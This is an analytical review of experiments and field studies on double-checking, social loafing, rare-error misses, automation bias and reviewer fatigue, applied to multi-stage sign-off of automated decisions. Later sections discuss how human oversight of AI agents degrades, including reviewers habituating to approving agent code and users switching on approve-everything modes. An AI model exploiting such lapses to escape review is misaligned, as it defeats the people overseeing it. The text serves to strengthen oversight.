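*Sequential Human Redundancy* (Cymek and Manzey, 2022) is the closest laboratory test of a serial review chain. In two experiments, people checked the quality of chemical products, either alone or after someone else had checked them. Only some second checkers saw the first checker's verdicts.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) report that second checkers who could see that the first person made almost no mistakes checked less and less often. They also missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole job alone. The pairs still caught more defects than a single checker did, and pairs whose second member could not see the first person's work caught nearly all of them.

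A second checker can slack off and still improve the total, because they work after the first checker and anything they find is added to what was already caught. If the first person catches 90 of 100 defects and the second finds only 3 of the remaining 10, the pair has caught 93. This is better than a single check as long as the first checker works as hard as someone working alone, which a finding about second checkers doesn't show.

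Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch attribute the second checker's loss of effort to motivation. If the first checker is good, extra effort adds little, and nobody can tell from the pair's result who made the effort. They cite a 1993 review by Karau and Williams, who found more social loafing when nobody could evaluate individual contributions, when the task seemed unimportant, when a colleague performed well and when the members' contributions were redundant. A legal reviewer at the end of a chain often follows capable colleagues, and often nobody counts the errors she misses.

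In one experiment, 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. Some students worked alone. The others got boards that an industrial robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with defects marked in red, and had to find anything the robot had missed. The robot's inspection was staged. The experimenters had marked every defect on the first 240 boards and left 5 of the 24 defects on the last 80 unmarked.

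Students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average (85%), and students following the robot found 3.30 (66%). The second inspectors didn't seem to be trying less, since both groups uncovered around 90% of each image, took about the same time and said they had put in a lot of effort.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suspect that the second inspectors looked at the defects without taking them in. They cite an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues in which people opened the information that would have revealed an error, but missed the error and had no idea what the information was. If this also happens in sign-off, the time a reviewer spent on a file, or a record that she opened it, is weak evidence that she examined it.

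The statistical evidence for the robot effect is weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits only a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers predicted the direction of the effect, but the result is based on five defects and 42 people.

It is also unclear whether having a partner caused the difference. Students working alone had something to find on about one board in four, while those following the robot went through 240 boards with no new defects. The lack of new defects could have dulled their attention, and the red marks may also have drawn it away from the rest of the board. Hiding the marks would remove both problems, because the second inspector would then have all the original defects to find.

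Removing the green ticks from the screen isn't enough to give a review chain this benefit. If a rejection ends the process, the legal reviewer knows that compliance and risk approved every case that reaches her, and their rejections have already removed most of the errors. For her check to be independent, she would also have to see at least some of the rejected cases.

Even with a weakened second check, the robot and the student together did better than a student alone. On the last 80 boards, the robot marked 19 of the 24 defects and the student found another 3.3 on average, for a total of about 22 if the student left the correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 19. The size of this gain depends on how reliable the experimenters made the robot, but its direction agrees with Cymek and Manzey's result.

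### Two people watching the same process

When two people monitor in parallel, both can put in less effort. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested this with 36 participants, nearly all students, in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. Software diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers and proposed what to do for each. To verify a diagnosis, participants had to open two sets of readings, and they had five seconds to start before the next chamber came up. They had to order chemicals and exchange coolant at the same time.

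Some participants believed they alone were watching the software. The experimenters introduced the others to a partner who would also watch it, and told them that only the pair's joint result would count. A chamber counted as checked if either partner had opened both readings.

| | Full checks out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 | 59% |
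| Both members combined | 125.0 | 87% |
| Both combined, if each had independently checked as often as a person alone (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

Members of a pair made about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone. The difference in performance between a pair as a whole and a single person was not statistically significant. Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can fully cancel the gain in reliability from adding a second checker.

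The averages support a milder conclusion, that loafing removed about half the benefit of adding a second person. The pairs made about 13 more checks than a single person, while two people working at full effort would have made about 25 more. An experiment with only about nine pairs could easily miss a real gain of 13 checks.

More worryingly, the pairs' clear lead in the first two of the twelve four-minute blocks almost disappeared in most of the later ones. People working alone had started to check more, while members of pairs checked slightly less.

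The software never made a mistake in this experiment, so the results show how often people checked it, not how many errors they caught. Some of the loafing may also have been sensible, because each participant was solely responsible for the chemicals and the coolant and could give these more attention when a partner was watching the software. Compliance officers also have other work, and may turn to it because a colleague has signed off.

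*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) describes two later experiments in which the software did fail. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the pair's result to count found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Another group shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance after the session. They checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and pairs in this group outperformed people working alone.

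A second reviewer would usually still help even if working in a pair made each person catch 25% fewer errors. If a lone reviewer catches two thirds of errors, each member of a pair would catch half, and together they would catch three quarters if they worked independently. The benefit disappears only if a lone reviewer catches about 89% or more. So the people working alone in Cymek's experiments may have been very good, or partners may have tended to miss the same failures. The experiments may also have been too small to detect a modest gain.

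The feedback result matters more for sign-off, because expecting feedback was enough to restore people's effort. A log that names who gave each approval doesn't create the same expectation if nobody ever tells the reviewers what they missed. To tell them, someone would have to know the right answer for at least some of the cases.

Cymek and colleagues also summarise several earlier experiments. Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey and colleagues (2013) found that when people believed a partner was monitoring a process too, they checked it less and were more likely to overlook failures that the automation hadn't reported. These experiments could not show whether two people did better than one, because people working alone already scored close to the maximum.

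The aviation researchers Skitka and Mosier, with colleagues, compared crews with individuals in studies from 2000 and 2001. Crews showed no obvious advantage in catching problems that the automation hadn't reported or in avoiding wrong automated instructions. Following a wrong instruction is the closer of the two mistakes to approving a wrong refusal. The 2000 study didn't measure how carefully each person monitored the system, so it can't show whether crew members relied on each other or both believed the same display.

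### Checking apart and checking together

Two checkers can also confer as they work. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This supports keeping reviewers apart, but comparing two kinds of pair doesn't show how much either improves on a single checker.

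Participants in the rail simulation were also more accurate at matching pieces of information than at analysing them critically. Interruptions had no measurable effect. The lower accuracy on analysis is a concern for reviewers of automated decisions, whose work often requires judgement.

Conferring gave better results in the proofreading experiment reported in *Why are four eyes better than two?* (Nihei, Terashima and colleagues, 2002). Sixteen students read two Japanese texts alone, and sixteen pairs read them from a shared booklet and discussed the errors they found. On average, the pairs found 9.94 of the 20 planted errors and the individuals found 6.31.

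Half of the planted errors were slips within a word, such as a missing letter. The other half changed the meaning, for example by replacing "went" with "did not go". The pairs caught many more slips than individuals did (5.6 of 10, against 2.4) but only slightly more errors of meaning (4.4 against 3.9, not a significant difference). Nihei and colleagues think that talking freed people from their usual habit of reading for sense, in which they mentally correct misspelled words without noticing.

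Comparing pairs with single readers does not show whether two reviewers should work together or apart, but the individual averages allow a rough answer. Two people reading separately would be expected to find at most about 4.3 of the slips and 6.2 of the errors of meaning between them, and fewer if some errors were harder to find than others. Talking therefore probably helped pairs find slips, but it may have made them worse at finding errors of meaning, which are closer to what a legal reviewer looks for.

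The pairs also needed about 28 minutes, compared with 18 for an individual, so they used about three times the labour to find just under 60% more errors. In another proofreading experiment, which Riefer published in 1993, one person read aloud while a partner followed the text silently. These teams found no more errors than two people reading separately.

Discussion might still help if it happens at a different time from checking. Some of Nihei's pairs talked about the kinds of error, and pairs tended to find more errors in the second half of the task, although the trend just missed statistical significance. Reviewers could meet to discuss the kinds of error they have been finding and then check individual cases without conferring, but none of these experiments tested that arrangement.

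### Why a review of nine studies found no benefit

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched for quantitative studies of double-checking outside healthcare and found only nine. Two were on aviation, three were on tasks in chemical manufacturing, and four were psychology experiments on proofreading and visual search. None of the nine showed that two people detected errors better than one. Most were of fair quality.

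This seems to contradict Cymek and Manzey, whose pairs did beat a single checker, but the different tasks probably explain much of the discrepancy. The aviation and chemical studies in the review may well be the aircrew and control-room experiments described above, in which people worked side by side and both could slacken. Cymek and Manzey's second checkers worked on what another person had already inspected, so they could add to the pair's total even with little effort. If several of the nine studies do come from the same Berlin laboratory and use similar software, they are also weaker evidence than nine independent failures to find a benefit.

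Blinding also matters, since Cymek and Manzey got their best results from pairs in which the second checker couldn't see the first one's verdicts. People who know they share a task, or who proofread aloud together, don't work under those conditions, however competent they are.

A small experiment can fail to find a significant benefit from a second checker when a useful one exists, as probably happened with the 87% and 78% in the control-room experiment. If people working alone catch nearly everything, a second person can't show an advantage. Whether a study finds a benefit can also depend on whether it measures how often people check or how many errors they catch.

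The review also came out in January 2023, shortly after Cymek and Manzey's paper, so its literature search had probably ended too early to include it. But Nihei and colleagues' proofreading result was two decades old by then, and it is hard to reconcile with a statement that two people never did better than one, unless the extra time they took counts against them.

The nine studies are good evidence that organisations adopted double-checking without much proof that it works, but weaker evidence that a second check is useless. Cymek and Manzey's experiments are a better guide to serial chains because their participants worked in series. A separate, larger body of evidence on double checks comes from hospital wards.

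### Two officials and a bribe

Organisations also require two signatures to prevent corruption, and economists have tested this use of the four-eyes principle separately. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants play bribers and officials for ten rounds. A briber could send money to an official, who could keep it and then choose whether to do the briber a favour. The public's loss from the favour always exceeded what the briber and the official gained from the deal.

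When one official decided alone, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. When two officials decided jointly, 47% succeeded, or 42% if they had to split the bribe, even though either official could block a deal. Officials who disagreed could exchange messages for a minute, and Schikora concludes from these messages that arguments about profit crowded out concern for others.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. They found no effect when people played once, but fewer bribes when people played repeatedly.

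One possible reason for the different results is that Schikora's officials could talk to each other. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, tested this with 177 participants who played for snacks. Individual officials accepted about half of the bribes whether or not they could chat, but chatting made their decisions much more alike. The share of bribes that both officials accepted was 25% without chat, as expected if they decided independently, and 41% with chat.

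Here too, the reviewers are not independent, but the cause is different. Schikora's officials knew what they were approving and profited from it, whereas a reviewer who approves by default doesn't know that anything is wrong. The bribery experiments give reason to doubt that a second signature prevents collusion, but they don't show how many honest mistakes it would catch.

### From students to compliance officers

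Most participants in these experiments were students working for course credit or a small payment. Sessions lasted from about half an hour in the rail simulation to 90 minutes in the circuit-board experiment. Participants in the control-room experiment earned €15 or three credit hours however carefully they checked. No participant risked losing a job or a professional licence by missing an error.

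Results from students in a laboratory could be too pessimistic or too optimistic about professionals. Professionals have more to lose from a mistake, which should make them more careful, at least if they expect someone to trace it back to them. But students know that researchers will analyse what they do, which may make them more careful too. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* reports the view of the robot experiment's researchers that motivation tends to fall much more in long shifts of routine work with little monitoring or feedback. In the same article, Cymek calls for tests with skilled workers in real workplaces.

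The loss of around a quarter in the control-room experiments is therefore a poor estimate of the loss in a legal department. The comparisons within the experiments should carry over better. Hiding a colleague's verdict helped students check chemical products, and it would probably help lawyers too, since they can rely on a colleague's judgement just as easily.

The errors in the laboratory were also unusually clear. A capacitor is either cracked or not, and the experimenters knew which. In legal review, two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a refusal letter gives an adequate reason, and there is no agreed answer to check them against. A reviewer who is unsure has more reason to defer to colleagues, so seeing their verdicts could do more harm in legal review than in quality control. The experiments can't confirm this. They also provide little evidence on how often a second checker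 wrongly rejects sound work, which is a large part of the burden of a review chain.

These experiments also did not test a third reviewer. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who assumed that adding people lowers each person's reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three, roughly the size of a compliance, risk and legal chain, would then still be more reliable than one person, but larger teams would eventually do worse. However, the losses in the control-room experiments were larger than the assumed 15%.

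Both checkers in the experiments also had to answer the same question, so the results apply most directly to questions that compliance, risk and legal share, such as whether the applicant's data are plausible.

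## Experiments on reviewing machine output when errors are rare or the queue is long

A reviewer who works alone can still miss wrong decisions. She may trust the software that recommended them (automation bias). She may see so few wrong decisions that she stops expecting them (the low-prevalence or rare-target effect). Or she may become less careful after hours of similar cases.

In sign-off, machine output, rare errors and long queues usually occur together. A lender's reviewer, for example, sees a long run of machine recommendations, nearly all of them sound. Experimenters can separate these conditions by making errors rare without involving a machine, by using a machine that is often wrong, or by keeping the error rate and the machine's involvement constant and measuring how performance changes over time.

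### Threshold and sensitivity

In the suspicion-score model, a reviewer rejects every case whose suspicion score is above a threshold, called her criterion. The model comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements. Suppose sound decisions score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′, measures how well she can tell wrong decisions from sound ones. It is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which here is 2.

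With a threshold of 1, she catches 84% of wrong decisions and objects to 16% of sound ones. Her catch rate could fall to 50% in several ways:

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions caught | Sound decisions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2, threshold 1 | 84% | 16% |
| Threshold rises to 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Sensitivity falls to 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Approves about 40% of cases unread | 50% | 9% |

The second column therefore helps identify what went wrong when the catch rate alone, at 50%, can't. If the reviewer's threshold has risen, her manager may be able to lower it by changing what she expects or what happens to her when she objects. If her sensitivity has fallen, perhaps because the case summary no longer includes a useful field, telling her to be more suspicious will mostly make her reject more decisions that are sound.

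### When errors are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported the founding experiment in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Participants searched, without machine advice, for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

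Most of this effect seems to come from the threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with targets in 1–30% of images and one with targets in about half. People needed much more evidence to report a target when targets were rare, with a standardised difference of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The standardised difference in sensitivity was 0.13, and its confidence interval included zero.

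The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, though its direction is hard to doubt. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published, and the analysis left out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because of missing data.

Raising the threshold can also be the right response when errors are rare. In the example above, the best threshold is 1 if half of all decisions are wrong and a missed error is as bad as a needless objection. If only 1% are wrong, the best threshold is 3.3, and a reviewer who uses it catches 10% of errors. If 1% are still wrong but a missed error is 30 times as bad as a needless objection, the best threshold is 1.6 and she catches 66%. The best threshold returns to 1 only if a missed error is 99 times as bad. So a lender can't tell whether its reviewers have become too lenient until it has decided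 how much worse a missed error is than a needless objection.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists and the other eight were each found by at least one.

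Cancers were rare in the clinic and common in the laboratory, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of rarity from the effect of setting. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. But a higher threshold for flagging cases doesn't, by itself, fit the false alarms very well. In the laboratory, the radiologists flagged 27% of the healthy cases. A threshold high enough to raise misses from 12% to 30% should have cut this to about 10%, but in the clinic it was 20%. If the radiologists had instead approved about a fifth of cases without proper attention, the expected figure would be 21%. This calculation uses only 50 healthy cases and pools different radiologists, so it is only a hint that inattention played a part.

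*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* makes a stronger version of that argument, proposing that people miss rare targets because they disengage from the task more often when targets are rare. One objection is that a reviewer who sometimes approves without looking should also show lower measured sensitivity, which would drop from 2 to about 1.3 in the table's last row. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop, although their result doesn't exclude a small one. Habit may also contribute, because people who have pressed "absent" hundreds of times can press it again before they finish deciding.

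A particular kind of error can be very rare even where errors overall are fairly common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A credit reviewer might stay alert to missing income figures, which she sees every day, but overlook a debt that belongs to a previous tenant.

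### From searching images to judging files

The laboratory effect depends on feedback, which reviewers of automated decisions seldom get. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where participants were told after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so participants learn to expect nothing. A compliance officer who never finds out whether a refusal was correct doesn't learn this from feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on her.

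The effect can reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they would have left out earlier. Deciding whether a refusal letter gives an adequate reason is more like sorting than like looking for a tool in a photograph. A legal reviewer who rarely sees a bad letter might therefore start objecting to acceptable ones. In more applied tasks, such as spotting road hazards or cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback generally removed the usual shift but did not reverse it.

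This is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. Radiologists in a screening clinic aren't given the correct answer after every image either, and they still missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Reviewers in a chain do get some feedback, but it is mostly complaints about sound decisions they blocked, which tend to raise their threshold for blocking.

These findings are compatible with the control-room experiments, in which people checked more carefully because they expected individual feedback after the session. Expecting that feedback gave them a reason to make an effort, while feedback after every image mainly teaches people how rare targets are. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of feedback given after a block of images, though all six estimates came from a single publication.

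### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias can occur when errors are common. In the classic experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999, students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some with the instruments alone. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it were far more likely to miss the event than those who didn't. Some also followed the aid's wrong instructions when correct instruments contradicted them.

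A randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested the same tendency with a chatbot. It recruited doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors the suggestions contained no errors, and for the other half the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

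Doctors with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The difference is 11.6 percentage points, a relative drop of about 14%, though AI-Rx and LaPresse's *AI in medicina* (2026) both call it a drop of 14 percentage points. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases fell by about 23 points.

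AI-Rx attributes the lower score to "AI exposure", but both groups had the chatbot, so the trial measured the harm done by wrong suggestions and can't show whether doctors with an imperfect chatbot do worse than doctors without one. The trial separates automation bias from the other two effects unusually well, because half of the cases contained errors and six cases are too few to cause fatigue.

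LaPresse also interviewed Ciccozzi and Branda, who discussed the trial in a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*. Ciccozzi says doctors with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable than younger ones. Branda says training in AI did not protect doctors and sometimes made them less vigilant. If Ciccozzi is right, an organisation can't assume that a senior lawyer will resist a confident recommendation better than a junior one.

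In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a randomised study of what doctors do when a system gets worse while they are using it (summarised in Neely, 2026, *A human in the loop is not a control*). An AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds, and the researchers lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. In the last block, they also mismatched the audio and visual cues.

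The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

The 58% looks less bad when compared with approving by default. A physician who accepted every answer would have been right 90% of the time at first and never at the end. The real physicians were somewhat less accurate than the AI when it was good, but they rejected more than half of its answers when every answer was wrong. They examined cases, but most of them failed to recognise a pattern across cases and conclude that the system itself was faulty.

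It is harder to say how much of the decline is due to automation bias, because Neely does not report how well the same physicians would have classified the same sounds unaided. The mismatched cues may also have made the final cases harder for anyone. Neely points out that 38% of participants were still in training and that real systems rarely fail so abruptly. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

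Neely would not expect a credit officer or a junior lawyer who approves an agent's output fifty times a day to do better than these physicians. That seems fair for judgements where the reviewer has only the machine's answer and her own impression, but it may be too pessimistic for checks with a definite answer, such as whether an address in a credit file matches the application.

### Forming a view first

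One group in the heart-sound study had to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is often proposed to reduce automation bias, but it did not improve performance. In the final block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had 48 physicians, so the 13-point gap may be partly chance, and it is safer to conclude that cognitive forcing didn't help than that it does harm.

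Other evidence is mixed. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on an August 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine*, whose findings suggest that making users commit to a first hypothesis may reduce overreliance. In an American study of 70 doctors, described in Life's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026), it made little difference whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctor. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI's opinion came first, 82% when it came second, and 75% when they used conventional sources instead.

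Judging before seeing the machine's recommendation is most useful when reviewers can reach a good answer by themselves. Their own answer gives them something to compare with the recommendation, but the comparison is of little use to a reviewer who can't tell a normal heart sound from an abnormal one. She has to choose between two answers she doubts, and after a long run of good answers from the machine, she will favour the machine's.

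Many sign-off screens don't require reviewers to give their own view. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes the interface of RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see the system's assessment and two buttons, one to validate it and one to change it. The paper argues that this probably encourages compliance, because officials never express their own judgement and the system's assessment serves as an anchor.

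### When reviewers change too much

Reviewers can also make results worse by intervening. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, most of them students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a mathematics test. Participants saw nine facts about each of 20 pupils, such as family background and favourite subject. For each set of five pupils, they chose to get estimates from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentile points, and told participants that both were equally accurate on average.

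In one group, the chosen estimate became the participant's answer, and participants chose the model 66% of the time. In the other group, participants could adjust the estimate before submitting it, and the share choosing the model was seven percentage points higher. They were also more confident in their answers than the first group.

The adjusted answers missed the pupil's true rank by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 when nobody could adjust them. Human review thus made the error slightly larger, by about 3%, while making people more willing to use the model.

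These participants changed 63% of the estimates rather than rubber-stamping them, even though accepting one took no effort because the answer was already filled in. An organisation that judged oversight by its override rate would have rated them highly.

Sele and Chugunova found some automation bias in the size of the changes. Participants were as likely to change the model's estimates as another person's, but when they did, they changed the model's by about 0.9 percentile points less. Some estimates from each source were at least 26 points off, which Sele and Chugunova defined as a large error. Participants changed 60% of these estimates and 64% of the more accurate ones, and they changed the more accurate ones by more. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human reviewers failed to act as an "emergency brake".

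That conclusion may be a little harsh. The participants had only the facts the model had already used. If a pupil with an unpromising profile did very well in the test, nothing on the screen would have revealed it, so participants couldn't tell a large error from any other estimate. The loan reviewers who couldn't see who owned the debt failed in a similar way. A reviewer who could phone the applicant would be much better placed than one who only rereads the model's inputs and may well just add noise.

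### When the queue is long

Research on declining vigilance goes back to the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. He had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Over a two-hour watch, they missed double steps more often after the first half hour than during it.

Mackworth's task is a better model for watching a live feed of payments than for signing off individual files. A watcher whose mind wanders for a second can miss a double step and can't go back to it. A loan refusal stays on the screen until somebody approves it, so a reviewer can recover from a lapse of attention if she hasn't already clicked.

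The most relevant recent data come from software development, where people review code changes proposed by AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes. It compares each person's earlier reviews with their later ones and reports that approval rose and scrutiny declined.

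Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but other explanations also fit. The agents may have improved, or reviewers may have learned which changes were safe to approve quickly. People who distrusted the agents may have stopped reviewing before they reached ten. Nobody planted errors in the code, so the approvals don't show whether reviewers caught fewer errors. The comparison also covers each reviewer's whole history, so it could mix tiredness within a day with habits formed over a much longer period.

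*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about AI agents that work on people's files, and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on a mode that allows every action without asking, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Fewer prompts would help the first group, while the second needed better information. These counts don't measure how common the problems are, since people who had no trouble had little reason to write a report.

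A proper test of workload would randomly assign reviewers to, say, 20 or 200 requests a day, with the same share of errors and the same time for each case. Few experiments seem to have done anything like this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) randomly assigned 80 volunteers to four designs of approval screen, but each made only 12 decisions, so it can't show how people review their two-hundredth request. The chatbot trial, with six cases, and Sele and Chugunova's experiment, with 20, have the same limitation.

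A longer queue normally leaves less time for each case and also tires reviewers. Without an experiment that varies time per case and fatigue separately, a manager can't tell whether reviewers need more time per case, more breaks or fewer cases.

### Whether better software makes a worse reviewer

In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, so they are least prepared when they are needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

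Better software makes errors rarer, and visual-search experiments support the prediction that people then miss a larger share of them. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if developers fix the obvious ones first. Visual-search experiments usually can't test this, because they aim to keep targets equally difficult while making them rarer.

People also trust better software more. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own research in which people came to rely on an assistant that gave direct answers and then became less able to detect even obvious errors, but he gives no figures. The heart-sound study shows that physicians were slow to notice a decline in the system, but no group worked with a poor system from the start, so it doesn't show that a good system made physicians perform worse than a bad one would have.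 The circuit-board experiment is better evidence, because students missed more defects when they followed a robot that had been reliable until then, though the robot's marks may also have distracted them.

Evidence is mixed on whether using AI makes doctors less skilled at working without it. Life describes a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers could not establish that AI caused the decline. A Norwegian study from 2026 followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no clear change in how well they worked without AI.

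Even a perfectly rational reviewer would catch a smaller share of errors after the software improved. Take the reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 again, and suppose that a missed error is 30 times as bad as a needless objection. She sets the best threshold for each version of the software:

| Per 10,000 decisions | Software wrong 1% of the time | Software wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 10 |
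| Catch rate | 66% | 23% |
| Wrong decisions that pass | 34 | 8 |
| Sound decisions rejected | 546 | 30 |

The reviewer's catch rate falls by about two thirds, but fewer wrong decisions get through and she blocks far fewer sound ones. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would think she had become careless.

A small improvement in the software is riskier. Suppose its error rate falls from 10% to 8%, so that 800 of every 10,000 decisions are wrong instead of 1,000. If the reviewer caught 84% of the errors before, 160 got through. If she relaxes and now catches fewer than 80%, more than 160 will get through, and the lender will end up with more wrong decisions than before the software improved.

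## Field studies of double checks and of sign-off under heavy caseloads

Laboratory experiments show what a second checker can catch, but not whether busy professionals check as their organisation's rules require. Researchers have studied compliance most closely in hospitals, where a second nurse often has to confirm a medicine before the patient receives it. Research on patent examiners, judges and bank staff covers a different problem, in which one professional must decide many written cases.

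### Double checks on children's wards

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) sent trained observers to follow 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records and counted errors, such as a wrong drug or dose. The count therefore didn't depend on nurses noticing and reporting mistakes.

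Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses, meaning that the nurses were not supposed to tell each other anything about the medicine before or during the check. Nurses double-checked 93.5% of these doses but independently checked only 36 (1%). In the other checks, one nurse told the second at least some of the details, such as the name of the drug. Compliance would have looked excellent in a log of signatures, because both kinds of check produce the same two signatures.

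| | Doses | Errors per 100 doses | Doses with at least one error | Doses with an error of moderate or serious potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check required, nurses did it | 3,332 | 72 | 40.5% | 11.3% |
| Check required, nurses skipped it or left it incomplete | 231 | 71 | 42.4% | 13.4% |
| Check optional, nurses did it | 416 | 29 | 26.2% | 7.5% |
| Check optional, nurses did not do it | 1,161 | 37 | 33.7% | 6.6% |

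Where the hospital required a double check, doses that got one had almost the same error rate as doses that didn't. This doesn't prove that primed checks are useless, because only 231 doses went without a required check, which makes the comparison imprecise. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). If 42% of doses have errors after a single check, that interval corresponds to an error rate of about 32% to 47% after a double check. The 231 doses may also have been unusual, since nurses presumably had some reason for skipping a check they almost always did.

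The time and money that double checks take are clearer than their benefit. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time spent looking for a colleague. Westbrook and colleagues estimated that double checks took 133 nurse-hours a day and cost A$2.7 million a year across the whole hospital.

When the check was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses. The adjusted odds of an error in those doses were 0.71 times the odds in single-checked doses. Severity was also lower by the study's overall measure, but that measure counts "no error" as the lowest grade, so a drop in minor errors is enough to improve it. Moderate or serious errors were slightly more common with a voluntary check (7.5% of doses) than without one (6.6%).

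Selection could explain the lower error rate, because nurses decided which doses to double-check. They were more likely to ask for a check when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse who isn't distracted probably makes fewer mistakes anyway. But selection could also hide some of the benefit. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for checks most often, and if they did so when they felt unsure, the double-checked doses were the riskier ones. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for experience and multitasking, but they had no measure of how careful nurses were or how unsure they felt about a dose.

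A check may plausibly work better when somebody asks for it. A nurse who says "I'm not sure about this calculation" tells her colleague where to look and why to expect an error. A compliance officer does the same by sending one doubtful case to legal, but legal gets no such signal from a workflow that sends it every case.

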